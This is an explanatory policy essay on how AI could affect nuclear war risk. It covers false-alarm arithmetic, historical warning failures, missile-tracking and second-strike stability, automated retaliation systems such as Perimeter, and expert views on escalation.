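Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and gives one false alarm per 100,000 hours, or about one every eleven years. If p is the chance that an attack begins in a given hour, then:

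chance that an alarm is right = 0.99p ÷ [0.99p + 0.00001 × (1 − p)]

Suppose that in quiet times p, the chance of an attack in any given hour, is 1 in 10 million, which adds up to a little under 0.1% a year. Ten million hours would then contain about one attack and 100 false alarms, so about 1% of alarms would be real. If p rises to 1 in 10,000 in a severe crisis, ten thousand hours would contain about one attack and an average of 0.1 false alarms, so about 91% of alarms from the same detector would be real.

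| False alarms | Alarm is right in quiet times | Alarm is right in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One per 100,000 hours | About 1% | About 91% |
| One per million hours | About 9% | About 99% |

The lower row shows what an AI developer might hope to offer, a detector with a tenth of the false alarms. This is a real improvement, and people would be right to find each alarm more persuasive, because it would be better evidence. But they may trust it more than the arithmetic justifies. A detector that gives one false alarm in 114 years would probably never give one during an officer's career, so the officer might come to think it infallible, even though about nine in ten of its alarms in quiet times would still be false.

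The risk of a mistaken launch is the rate of false alarms multiplied by the chance that leaders act on one. If better software cuts false alarms to a tenth of their current rate but makes leaders twenty times as likely to act on each, the risk doubles. Nobody knows how likely leaders are to act on a false alarm, so nobody can say which effect would be larger.

Leaders can also misjudge p. A president who wrongly believes that the adversary is preparing to strike may think an alarm is 91% likely to be real when the correct figure is 1%, even though the detector is working as specified.

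Real warning systems have produced many more false indications than the detector in the example. Hart and Goldwater counted 78 conferences held in 1979 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America, or one every four or five days. Four events between January 1979 and June 1980 escalated to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders. That is about one per 3,300 hours, thirty times the rate in the example. With p at 1 in 10 million, an alarm that led to such a conference would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being correct.

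Frequent errors accustomed officers to disbelieving warnings, which could lead them to dismiss a real one. In the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown promised President Carter that repeated false alarms would not cause anyone to ignore a real alert.

The American two-sensor rule, which Hart and Goldwater considered critical, protects against error only if the sensors fail separately. The illustration can be extended to two sensors, each with the original false-alarm rate. If their errors are unrelated, both will err in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, and a double alarm in quiet times is right 99.9% of the time. If one AI model interprets both sensors, and one in a hundred of its errors appears in both channels, double false alarms become a thousand times as common. A double alarm is then right only about half the time, though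 officers would see the same two confirmations on their screens.

If three intelligence agencies use the same language model to read the same material, their analysts can all make the same mistake, so their agreement may amount to little more than one opinion.

### Four false alarms and what AI might have changed

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD falsely showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The system automatically sent the same picture to Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, blames a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive disputes this and describes test software that entered the live display in a way engineers could not reproduce.

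Officers at several command posts had doubts within about a minute. Brown set out the evidence in a report to Carter, which Odom passed on to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars were working normally and detected none, and the satellites showed no matching launches. Officers declared the alarm false in under six minutes. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft still took off, though the president was not on board.

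AI could have helped by monitoring the raw sensor data and flagging that it contradicted the display. A simple comparison program could have done that too, and people did it without help. A model that relied on the corrupted data would probably have made things worse, because it would have been trained largely on simulated raids, and the false alarm was a simulated raid.

The failure on 3 June 1980 was much cruder. NORAD's computers constantly sent other command posts a message reporting zero missiles, to test the lines. A faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. Strategic Air Command's display showed 2 missiles and then 200, and bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The officers had good reason to doubt the warning, because data directly from the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts saw different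 attacks.

The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Under standing procedures, that conference prompted the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for take-off, and the plane took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. Engineers then installed a software fix, which failed to catch the same fault when it returned on 6 June.

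Software trained to spot anomalies would probably have recognised that the messages were garbled. A language model that summarised them for a commander might have done harm, because the inconsistencies revealed the fault, and a fluent summary could have hidden them.

In a well-known story about one of these alarms, Brzezinski heard by telephone that 2,200 missiles were coming and was a minute from waking Carter when the all-clear arrived. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 a.m. on 3 June 1980. The later date fits the other records better, since Hart and Goldwater write that the June alarm began at 2:26 a.m.

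Official judgments of the danger also differ. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to unleashing nuclear war. In 1985 GAO, the audit agency of Congress, testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgments can be true, because sending crews to their bombers is far short of ordering a launch. GAO also found that year that false events "have not stopped", despite years of repairs.

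Scott Sagan, a Stanford scholar of nuclear accidents, argues that the outcome might have been worse if the alarms had coincided with high tension or a Soviet missile test. Such a coincidence was quite possible. Odom (1980) told Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that Soviet forces had fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise in March 1980, and that the area one of them might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

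The Soviet missile warning system gave a false alarm on 26 September 1983, when tension was already high. In June the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, had told an American envoy that the superpowers were approaching a "red line" of nuclear war through miscalculation, according to notes published by the National Security Archive (2013). Early in September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. On the 26th, the new Oko satellite system reported one American missile launch, then four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had hit a satellite's sensors at an angle that set off the false alarm.

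Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported that the alarm was false. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. Ground radars never detected any missiles, but they could not have detected them until several minutes after launch, so Petrov had to decide before the best independent evidence was available.

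A model trained on years of images of sunlit clouds might well have classified the flashes as a false alarm, but Oko had not been running long enough to collect those images. A model that also used political tension as an input could have made the alarm look more credible by raising its estimate of p. Petrov's best argument was about strategy, which an image classifier cannot evaluate. A modern language model could produce his argument, but it could just as easily produce a plausible case for a small opening strike.

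In the fourth case, the sensors worked. On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators saw a multi-stage rocket that resembled a missile from an American submarine. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes, radar tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Relations with the West were fairly good, and there was only one rocket. Public accounts don't identify anyone who doubted the alarm as Petrov did, and specialists still disagree about how seriously Russian commanders took it.

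Software that matched radar tracks with notices of planned launches might have resolved the matter in seconds, but passing on the notice would also have resolved it. A classifier trained only on flight paths could have increased the alarm, because the rocket flew like a missile.

In all four cases, people had some evidence or argument from outside the faulty channel. This supports using AI as an extra check much more than using it to interpret everything the officers see. But the cases cannot show how reliable those officers are, because every alarm in the series ended safely, and that could be due to excellent safeguards or to a good deal of luck.

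### Advice that leaders cannot check

Leaders can get bad advice from software even when the sensors are accurate. Suppose that two nuclear powers are fighting a conventional war and one moves missiles out of their garrisons. The other side's software combines satellite images, intercepted messages and data from past exercises, and estimates that a nuclear strike is likely within the hour. It then ranks an early strike first among the available responses, on the ground that the country could lose its own missiles by waiting. The president would have to decide within minutes, before analysts could check the chain of inferences, which might take them days.

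The way AI systems present information adds to the problem. In a paper for the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop, Jon Wolfsthal compared a green box reading "missile fueling identified" with a flashing red one reading "missile launch preparation detected". Both messages could be based on the same satellite image. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball 2026) raises a related worry that commanders will choose from a computer-generated menu that leaves out more creative solutions. Even a leader who rejects every option on the list may not think of one that is missing, such as telephoning the adversary.

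Long asks at what point digital aids for nuclear decisions become dangerous. American presidents already use a paper binder, the Black Book, to help them make these decisions quickly. Putting its contents on a tablet would change little. The tablet could then offer links to databases, predict what information the president wants and finally recommend courses of action, with their advantages and drawbacks. Long thinks each step is potentially reasonable but probably riskier than the one before.

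Presidents cannot personally verify what their human advisers tell them either. Wolfsthal argues that software should still meet a higher standard because Congress confirms or promotes many of those advisers, which makes them part of a system of checks and balances. A president can also ask several people who have reached their views separately. That protection disappears if every adviser has prepared for the meeting with the same AI summary, and automation bias would make the summary harder to challenge.

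Too little trust in AI can also cause trouble. The Institute for Security and Technology's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which confusion grew as the organisers gave AI tools a larger role in decision-making. Industry participants expected the officials to use the tools decisively, but the officials replied that the tools were untrustworthy and unfamiliar. The anecdote comes from a letter to supporters, so it is weak evidence, but people could plausibly lose time in a crisis by arguing about whether to believe the software.

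### Conventional forces that outpace their commanders

War could also escalate through AI that has no connection to nuclear command. For example, targeting software might find radars, mobile launchers and command posts and assign weapons to them within minutes. One of these targets might also serve the enemy's nuclear forces, and the attacker might destroy it without considering how the enemy would interpret the strike. Having lost part of its warning network, the enemy might put its nuclear missiles on alert. The attacker's software could then detect the missiles moving and classify this as preparation for a launch, which would put the attacker under pressure to strike them too. If both sides' systems work in minutes, several exchanges could take place before either government has understood the first.

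Human control of individual attacks would not necessarily prevent this. An officer can approve each target correctly under the rules without seeing the pattern that the enemy sees. Commanders might also hesitate to slow their systems down if they thought the enemy would not do the same.

Kimball argues that AI-enabled weapons could provoke nuclear retaliation by hitting nuclear-related sites, and writes that India launched such an attack during its 2025 conflict with Pakistan. He gives no details, and India denied hitting a suspected nuclear storage site. The conflict ended in a ceasefire after four days, so both governments were still able to stop fighting. Kimball proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks", controls that would block AI-enabled actions likely to lead to nuclear escalation.

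An Atlantic Council study concluded that decisions to escalate will still depend on effects on the ground, whether or not AI was involved, although AI's speed and opacity leave more room for misperception. The destruction of an early-warning radar, for example, would be alarming whether a person or an AI chose the target. AI would add to the danger by making such strikes more frequent or by giving the two sides less time to explain themselves. No known conflict has gone through the full sequence, so this part of the case is mostly reasoning from how the systems work.

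### Where the expert roundtables agreed and split

Nuclear and AI specialists discussed these dangers at three American meetings. The Federation of American Scientists gathered 30 people in February 2025 and more than 60 in February 2026, both times with funding from the Future of Life Institute. The Institute for Security and Technology's workshop in April 2025 included a former head of Strategic Command, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Palantir, according to the institute's *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025).

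Participants in all three meetings favoured keeping people in control of nuclear decisions. Those at both of the Federation's meetings thought AI fairly safe for maintenance and logistics, but much riskier when it supports a decision to use nuclear weapons. Testing was another shared concern. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025) reports that no existing framework can credibly certify AI for military systems, let alone for nuclear command, and calls for wargames that test decision-support tools under stress.

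In 2025, some participants supported using AI to give leaders more time to decide, while others feared it would give them less. At the 2026 meeting of the Federation of American Scientists, one panellist argued that communicating through diplomats and other human channels can calm a crisis because it forces governments to move slowly. Speed was the most consistent worry at that meeting, but participants did not agree on whether AI would make nuclear weapons safer or more dangerous.

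Participants in the 2025 workshop also disagreed about how leaders would respond to AI. Some expected older national leaders to distrust it, and others said that leaders often accept it more readily than their staff do. Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology, has said that nuclear operators are reluctant to adopt AI because they doubt the quality of the data, but he expects it to "seep" into warning, intelligence and planning. If he is right, the risk may grow through many small purchases that nobody regards as a decision to put AI in nuclear command. The Federation's 2026 report recommends new testing and approval before any support tool moves into a more sensitive role.

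The meetings help show which arguments persuade specialists, but they did not measure any risk. The Institute for Security and Technology wrote four imaginary futures for its workshop, and in three of them AI errors had already caused false alarms or near misses. The organisers asked participants not to "fight the scenario".

### The case that AI would prevent mistakes

Long offers the best reply. The American warning system is already semi-automated and has all the faults that the Cold War record shows. AI could compare a new detection with decades of real launches and with intelligence about whether the adversary's forces are ready to fight. Long accepts that AI might raise a false alarm, but considers the added risk "likely modest" compared with that of the existing system. On this argument, critics should be comparing AI with a tired officer looking at an ambiguous screen rather than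 with a perfect one.

The Cold War record partly supports him. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences in eighteen months, all prompted by real physical phenomena or by adjustments to the sensors. Warning systems therefore collect many examples of events that are not attacks, which a model needs to learn to reject them. Saltini found that experts from China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States all saw value in using AI to detect threats earlier, though they worried about opaque and unreliable models. Long adds that machine learning already helps American analysts sort satellite images for targeting, and may reduce errors like the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Fewer such errors would lower the risk of unintended escalation in a conventional war.

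AI might also give governments more time by warning them of a crisis before any missile is launched. *AI for Strategic Warning* (2025), by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, and CETaS, a British research centre, assesses how much current systems can help governments anticipate geopolitical events. A government that saw a crisis coming could open talks or move its forces out of danger, which would help far more than an extra minute during an alarm.

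But a forecast of war also raises p. If a president receives a software forecast on Monday that an attack is likely that week, a false alarm on Wednesday will look much more convincing. Long's proposal to add intelligence about enemy readiness to the assessment of an alarm has the same drawback when that intelligence is wrong. The benefit is most secure where AI checks the sensors separately and people can see when its results differ from the existing system's, and least secure where one model produces the forecast, interprets the alarm and writes the president's briefing.

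Long may be right that the added risk is modest. Testing this would require running a new model alongside the existing system for years, without letting the model influence any decision, and comparing their errors. But the trial would include no real attacks, and it would not show how a president would respond to a warning from a machine that had never been wrong.

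## The view that AI weakens deterrence and feeds an arms race

Apart from the danger of false warnings, AI could make war more likely even if no machine or person made a mistake. If software helped one country find its rival's hidden missiles, the rival could no longer count on striking back after an attack. Its leaders would then have reason to build more weapons, scatter them or prepare to fire them sooner.

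Horowitz (2026), a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that a government's confidence in its ability to retaliate is the deciding factor in how much risk it takes with AI in its nuclear systems. In his view, a government that trusts its second-strike forces has little reason to take such risks, while one that doubts them may automate more of the work. He adds that evidence is scarce because armed forces have only begun to bring modern AI into the nuclear field.

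### How better tracking could make war more likely

Besides submarines, Russia and China rely on missiles carried on large lorries that move between hiding places. Both forces survive because an attacker cannot find every submarine or lorry. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), an essay on the future of retaliatory forces, warned that better detection might expose even weapons on the move.

Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and security at the Carnegie Endowment, described how AI might help find mobile launchers when he was interviewed in 2026 by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast. He said the United States probably collects more satellite images, intercepted signals and aircraft data than its analysts can process. A model trained on pictures of launchers, including some from parades in Beijing, could pick out likely launchers and greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search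 and bombard.

The attacker would still have to hit a lorry-mounted launcher that may have driven off. A launcher travelling at 30 km an hour could be anywhere within 5 km of its last known position after ten minutes, a circle of about 79 square kilometres. Halving the missile's flight time would cut that area to a quarter. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes a model of this problem from RAND, an American research organisation. With a ten-minute flight, an attacker would need three 475-kiloton submarine warheads to cover one launcher, or five 100-kiloton ones. One or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby would be enough, and even conventional weapons might work if they were fired from a few minutes away.

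Conventional weapons matter here because a threat to use them is much easier to believe than a nuclear threat. But basing them close to a state's launchers would alarm that state, and each opportunity to strike would last only minutes, so both sides would have a reason to move first in a crisis.

A state that fears for its launchers can protect itself in several ways, all of them risky. It can build more missiles, which may lead its rival to do the same. It can scatter its launchers and drive them faster, which would cause more accidents. It can adopt launch on warning, which makes any false alarm more dangerous. If the state fears losing contact with its forces, it can let junior commanders fire, which increases the number of people who could start a nuclear war.

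Russia may have taken some of these steps already. Geist and Lohn write that Russia once planned to scrap its large silo-based missiles and rely on mobile ones. It seems to have changed the plan out of anxiety about American tracking, and it invested in the Sarmat, a heavy missile whose silo would be unlikely to survive a first strike without active defences. They infer that Russia would launch during an attack instead of waiting it out.

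### RAND's workshops in 2017

Geist and Lohn's report is based on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017, with 16, 19 and 15 participants. Nuclear specialists, AI researchers and officials discussed how AI might affect nuclear security by 2040. They broadly agreed that advanced AI could seriously weaken strategic stability but disagreed about how, even with others in their own profession.

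Participants at the second workshop, in San Francisco, disagreed about whether AI could track a rival's retaliatory forces. A group made up mainly of nuclear specialists concluded that AI could allow a state to find and target them. Another group, which included a prominent expert on neural networks that learn to create realistic fakes, thought states would be able to fool the software. At the third workshop, policy specialists suggested attacking the sensors and communications that supply the AI with data.

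Geist and Lohn sort the opinions into three camps. "Complacents" thought the data too poor and the problem too complex for AI to change much. "Alarmists" feared that software that barely worked would frighten rivals and might then fail in use. "Subversionists" focused on how an enemy could trick AI by hacking it, corrupting its training data or manipulating its inputs. Such tricks could reassure a state that knew how to hide its missiles from the software, but a state that thought it could blind its rival's warning system might be tempted to attack.

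Participants agreed that the riskiest time would come just after AI made something new possible, before people understood its limits. Geist and Lohn add that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". A government cannot inspect its rival's software, and the rival has no easy way to prove that the software would fail. A state that underestimates the system could lose its whole deterrent, so planners have reason to assume the worst. Even though Washington is interested in tracking the launchers of minor nuclear powers, Moscow and Beijing worry that the method could one day work on their own missiles.

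A rival's progress in AI is harder to judge than its progress in most military technology. Other states would notice a country covering the seabed with sensors, but might not notice that it had become much better at analysing satellite images it already had.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes an early 2023 experiment in which 29 people with at least ten years of national security experience played through a simulated crisis between two fictional nuclear states. One group received an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, while the other learned only that those capabilities were unknown. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they handled the initial crisis, and most players in each combined diplomacy with other kinds of pressure. This is some evidence against the idea that uncertainty about AI makes leaders aggressive. But both states in the game had a second-strike capability,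 so the players had no particular reason to fear that AI would disarm them. With only 29 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

### An example with 50 launchers

The following calculation uses invented numbers. A state has 50 mobile launchers, and an attacker finds and destroys each one with probability p, independently of the others. Then:

average number of survivors = 50 × (1 − p)

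chance that none survives = p⁵⁰

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | About 60% |
| 0.999 | 0.05 | About 95% |

Even a highly successful attack, with a 90% chance of destroying each launcher, would have only a 1 in 200 chance of destroying them all. If the chance for each launcher rose to 99%, about two attacks in five would still leave at least one. The attacker has to find each launcher and then destroy it, so reaching 99% overall requires about 99.5% success at each step.

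The same table shows why the victim might still panic. Suppose the true figure is 0.9 and the attacker knows it, but the victim fears it is 0.99. The attacker would have almost no hope of destroying every launcher, while the victim would believe it had a 60% chance of losing them all. To bring that chance back down to 0.5% by building alone, the victim would need more than 500 launchers, so a modest overestimate of a rival's software could seem to justify a tenfold expansion.

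The launchers' chances of survival would be correlated, because one software fault or one new type of camouflage could protect all of them at once. In the extreme case, the whole system works against every launcher nine times in ten and otherwise finds none. An average of five launchers would still survive, but the chance that none survives would be 90%, compared with 0.5% if each launcher's survival were independent. In the other 10% of cases, all 50 would be left to retaliate. For a given average, correlation therefore makes complete success more likely and failure far worse. An attacker could not learn how correlated the failures were without attacking.

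If the victim adds 200 dummy launchers that the attacker cannot tell from real ones, an attacker with enough weapons for 100 targets would destroy about 20 of the 50 real launchers and leave about 30 intact, even if it destroyed 99% of what it aimed at. Software that recognised real launchers 95% of the time would help the attacker a great deal, but it would still mistake two or three of them for dummies.

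An attacker would also have to destroy the victim's submarines. If the victim has four at sea and the attacker has an even chance of sinking each, the chance of sinking all four is about 6%. Even with a 99% chance of destroying each launcher on land, and so a 60% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would have only about a 4% chance of destroying both the launchers and the submarines. Missing one submarine would matter far more than missing one launcher because, as Winter-Levy notes, a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

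Missile defence helps an attacker by stopping some of the warheads fired in retaliation. Suppose the other side has 50 launchers with one warhead each, and the attacker destroys each launcher with probability 0.9. The chance that no warhead lands is about 0.5% without missile defences and about 36% with defences that stop 80% of the warheads fired. If each launcher carries three warheads, the 36% falls to about 8%, so adding warheads is an obvious response to a rival's missile defences.

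### Whether the weapons can still hide

Submarines are the strongest part of the case for continued deterrence. Seawater blocks radar and bends and scatters sound, and modern boats are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez examined quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics. He found that only AI-assisted processing of passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal, offered a real but incremental improvement in detection. In his judgment, none of these technologies poses a meaningful near-term threat to missile submarines that can survive today.

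Stefanick (2025) adds in *Undersea nuclear forces* that states can use the same sensors and underwater drones to protect their submarines from pursuers. This helps Russia and China in particular, because their boats usually stay closer to home. Horowitz points out that underwater drones have little power and communicate poorly, so better software alone would not make the ocean transparent.

From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. Any new tracking advantage might also be temporary, but a rival would not know how long it would last. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan warns that AI able to locate submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate. Forecasters in the 2024 study of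 nuclear risk disagreed about whether easier detection would raise or lower the danger of catastrophe.

Mobile launchers are more exposed, but cheap countermeasures can protect them. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who took part in the 80,000 Hours interview, mentions decoys, netting over roads, and movement at night or under cloud. In a crisis, the defender could also attack the satellites tracking the launchers, although this would be highly provocative. An attacker has to locate every launcher at the same moment and keep sending updates to weapons in flight, so the defender only has to disrupt this process in a few places.

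AI can also help a state hide its missiles. RAND's *Military Deception* (2019) suggested that deception might be AI's most valuable military use. A defender could use AI to plan launcher routes that avoid satellites, or to generate radio traffic that makes a decoy convoy seem real. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) treats hiding versus finding as one of the four competitions, and the report Burdette led for RAND advises the American military to look for ways to use AI in deception. So a state that falls behind in AI does not need to match its rival's best models to keep its missiles hidden.

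Missile defence is harder still. A defence system has to detect and destroy perhaps hundreds of warheads within 30 minutes, and the attacker can add decoys for less than the defender pays for interceptors. Machine learning could help to tell warheads from decoys, but a rival could stage misleading missile tests to corrupt its training data. Winter-Levy cites an estimate of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

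The opposing case relies on AI helping to invent new technology. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that AI-assisted research could change the balance by the mid-2030s. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale says an attacker would want a combination of sensors that find submarines and launchers, missiles precise enough to keep deaths low, and defences that stop any surviving weapons. Such defences would make an imperfect first strike more tolerable, as in the calculation above.

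*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), presents a thought experiment, not a forecast, in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. Each decade would then bring a century of progress. Before the last of the planned Columbia-class submarines went on its first patrol, science would be fifty years ahead of where designers expected it to be at the end of that submarine's service life.

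Sanchez and Pimpale mostly answer different questions, since Sanchez assessed technologies that engineers can already describe and Pimpale considers what much faster research might produce. The important unknown is how quickly governments could turn a discovery into a working force. They would still have to build the sensors, place them near hostile coasts and train people to use them, and their rivals would see much of this. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military effect depends mainly on how well organisations absorb it.

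### How certain an attacker would have to be

A state can deter an attack even if its nuclear forces are not perfectly hidden, as long as its rival doubts that a first strike would destroy them all. No government can rehearse a strike on all of another country's launchers, submarines and command posts, so it would have to estimate its chance of success from simulations. Lalwani asks whether a president told that AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon would believe it and risk the country on that belief.

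Specialists disagree about how much certainty is enough. Many academic theorists think that destroying 90% of a large arsenal would be pointless, because the remaining 10% could still devastate the attacker. American policy, however, has long followed damage limitation, which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On that view, AI could make American threats to escalate more believable well before it made a disarming strike possible.

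The need for near-certainty is a good reason to doubt that a government would attack in calm times just because its software had improved. It is less reassuring in a crisis, when a leader who thinks war is coming anyway may compare an imperfect first strike with waiting to be hit. The other side's fear of such a strike can also make war seem closer to both. Winter-Levy expects deterrence to survive but worries about periods when AI improves faster than states can adapt. This could happen without extraordinary progress, because bureaucracies can be slow.

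### Racing for nuclear weapons and for AI

Efforts to protect second-strike forces could start an arms race even if every force survived. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) described the United States, China and Russia as sharply increasing their investment in tracking mobile missiles, and identified larger nuclear forces as one way to offset this tracking. Each side might consider its own measures defensive. But if one side added launchers, the other would need more sensors and warheads to cover them.

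Arsenals are growing, though not necessarily because of AI. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, write that China is on course to expand its arsenal from roughly 600 warheads to about 1,500 by 2035. They also note the expiry of New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons. China has reasons besides AI to expand, including American missile defences and conventional weapons, and nobody has isolated AI's contribution.

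Competition over AI also creates pressure to move quickly. Commanders want software that lets them act faster than an opponent, and a government that expects to lose a conventional war quickly may loosen its control over nuclear weapons in advance. A state that fears falling behind may field AI before it has finished testing the system. Horowitz expects people to be most overconfident about a technology while it is new, when they have heard what it is supposed to do but seen few of its failures, though they may later trust it too little.

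Horowitz also sees restraints, because armed forces want weapons that work and many officers distrust systems they cannot test properly. He proposes that rivals share information about incidents involving autonomous systems, as the superpowers did for naval encounters in the Cold War. Geist and Lohn suggest verifiable agreements to keep certain weapons away from mobile launchers. Such agreements could be easier to check than limits on software, because missiles and bases are visible.

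### Perimeter and the temptation to automate retaliation

Late in the Cold War, Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation, so they developed a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it worked. Once someone activated it, Perimeter used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked the communications link to the leadership. If the link was dead, the system passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

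A person would still have made the final decision. Soviet officials reportedly considered a fully automatic version but rejected it. In most accounts, the system also included rockets that would have transmitted the launch order to the forces, but specialists disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. According to Russian media accounts that Geist and Lohn cite, the system still exists and uses some kind of AI.

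The best argument for an automated retaliation system, or "dead hand", is that it could make leaders more patient. If they trusted that retaliation would follow even after their deaths, they would have less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American analysts, argued in 2019 that the United States needed its own dead hand because faster and stealthier weapons left less time to respond. Britain pursues a similar aim without automation. Its submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country.

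An automatic launch system would leave fewer steps between a false detection or a hack and a launch. It could also turn a conventional war nuclear if an attacker cut communications for some other purpose. Russia has not matched the public commitments to human control that the United States, Britain, France and China have made.

### Would an automated threat be more believable?

Automation could also help an aggressor. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when carrying it out would invite destruction in return. A leader may make the threat believable by handing the decision to a computer, which has no fear of retaliation. Thomas Schelling, a Cold War strategist, compared such a standoff to two drivers speeding towards each other, where one can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel.

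Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, during which President Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if the alliance used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision to launch. In the other, AI would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO's attack. British and American intelligence confirmed that this system was on.

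The first study told participants whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The second and third left this out, which weakened the contrast. Members of the public each saw one version, while members of parliament saw both in random order.

| Participants | Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO acted | Support for NATO action despite the threat | Fear of accidental nuclear use |
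|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower with automation | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher with automation | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference (about 39% for both) | About 9 points lower with automation | No significant difference |

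The results only partly support the theory. Automation made the threat more believable to the public in both studies, but it significantly reduced public support for defying the threat only in the first. In that study, the share strongly opposed to defying Putin rose from 10.9% to 20%, but between 42% and 47% still supported NATO action. The politicians became more willing to back down, although they did not find the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain about how a machine would behave, or may have thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters, but the experiment did not test either explanation.

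An earlier version of the study, *Out of the Loop* (2025), by Schwartz and Horowitz, also compares these threats with a vague one that did not mention nuclear use. Both explicit threats were more believable and more effective than the vague one, so some of the effect that one might credit to automation came from making the threat explicit. Compared with the vague threat, the automated one also made the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament. A country that made an automated threat might therefore win a crisis but then face a better-armed opponent.

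Real governments would not receive the confirmation that participants in the experiments did. Russia would be unlikely to show its source code to NATO, and a leader could claim to have activated a system that did not exist. Schwartz and Horowitz think even a doubtful claim could have some effect, because the consequences of ignoring it could be so severe. But their experiments measured how people respond to a threat on paper. They did not test whether a leader would give up control to make one, and leaders usually guard that control closely.

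Schwartz and Horowitz consider stronger second-strike forces the surest protection against this kind of blackmail, and expect them to reduce the temptation to automate as well. But a rival may see the same forces as preparation for an attack. Geist and Lohn, for example, think Russia probably conceived Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone with a nuclear warhead, as a last means of retaliation if American defences stopped its missiles, but Western observers took it for a doomsday weapon.

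## The view that AI alone is unlikely to start a major war

A false alarm, a breakthrough in tracking missiles or an automated threat leads to war only if leaders decide to fight, and some security scholars doubt that they would. These scholars accept that AI will change how armed forces fight, and some expect it to make war more likely. But they think governments have strong reasons to stop short of a major war, and that AI leaves most of those reasons in place.

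### Six routes from AI to war

In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War* (2025), an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, RAND researchers Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak examined six ways AI might contribute to a war and concluded that these were unlikely to trigger a major one directly. They argued that leaders tend to manage crises instead of escalating them, that nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and that institutions, human oversight and crisis-management arrangements limit the remaining risk.

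AI could shift the balance of power and lead a government to think it had new opportunities for aggression. Its leaders would have to believe that their advantage was large, that they could use it before rivals caught up, and that it would protect them from retaliation. The last belief is the hardest to hold between nuclear powers, because even a state that won every conventional battle could have its cities destroyed in a nuclear strike.

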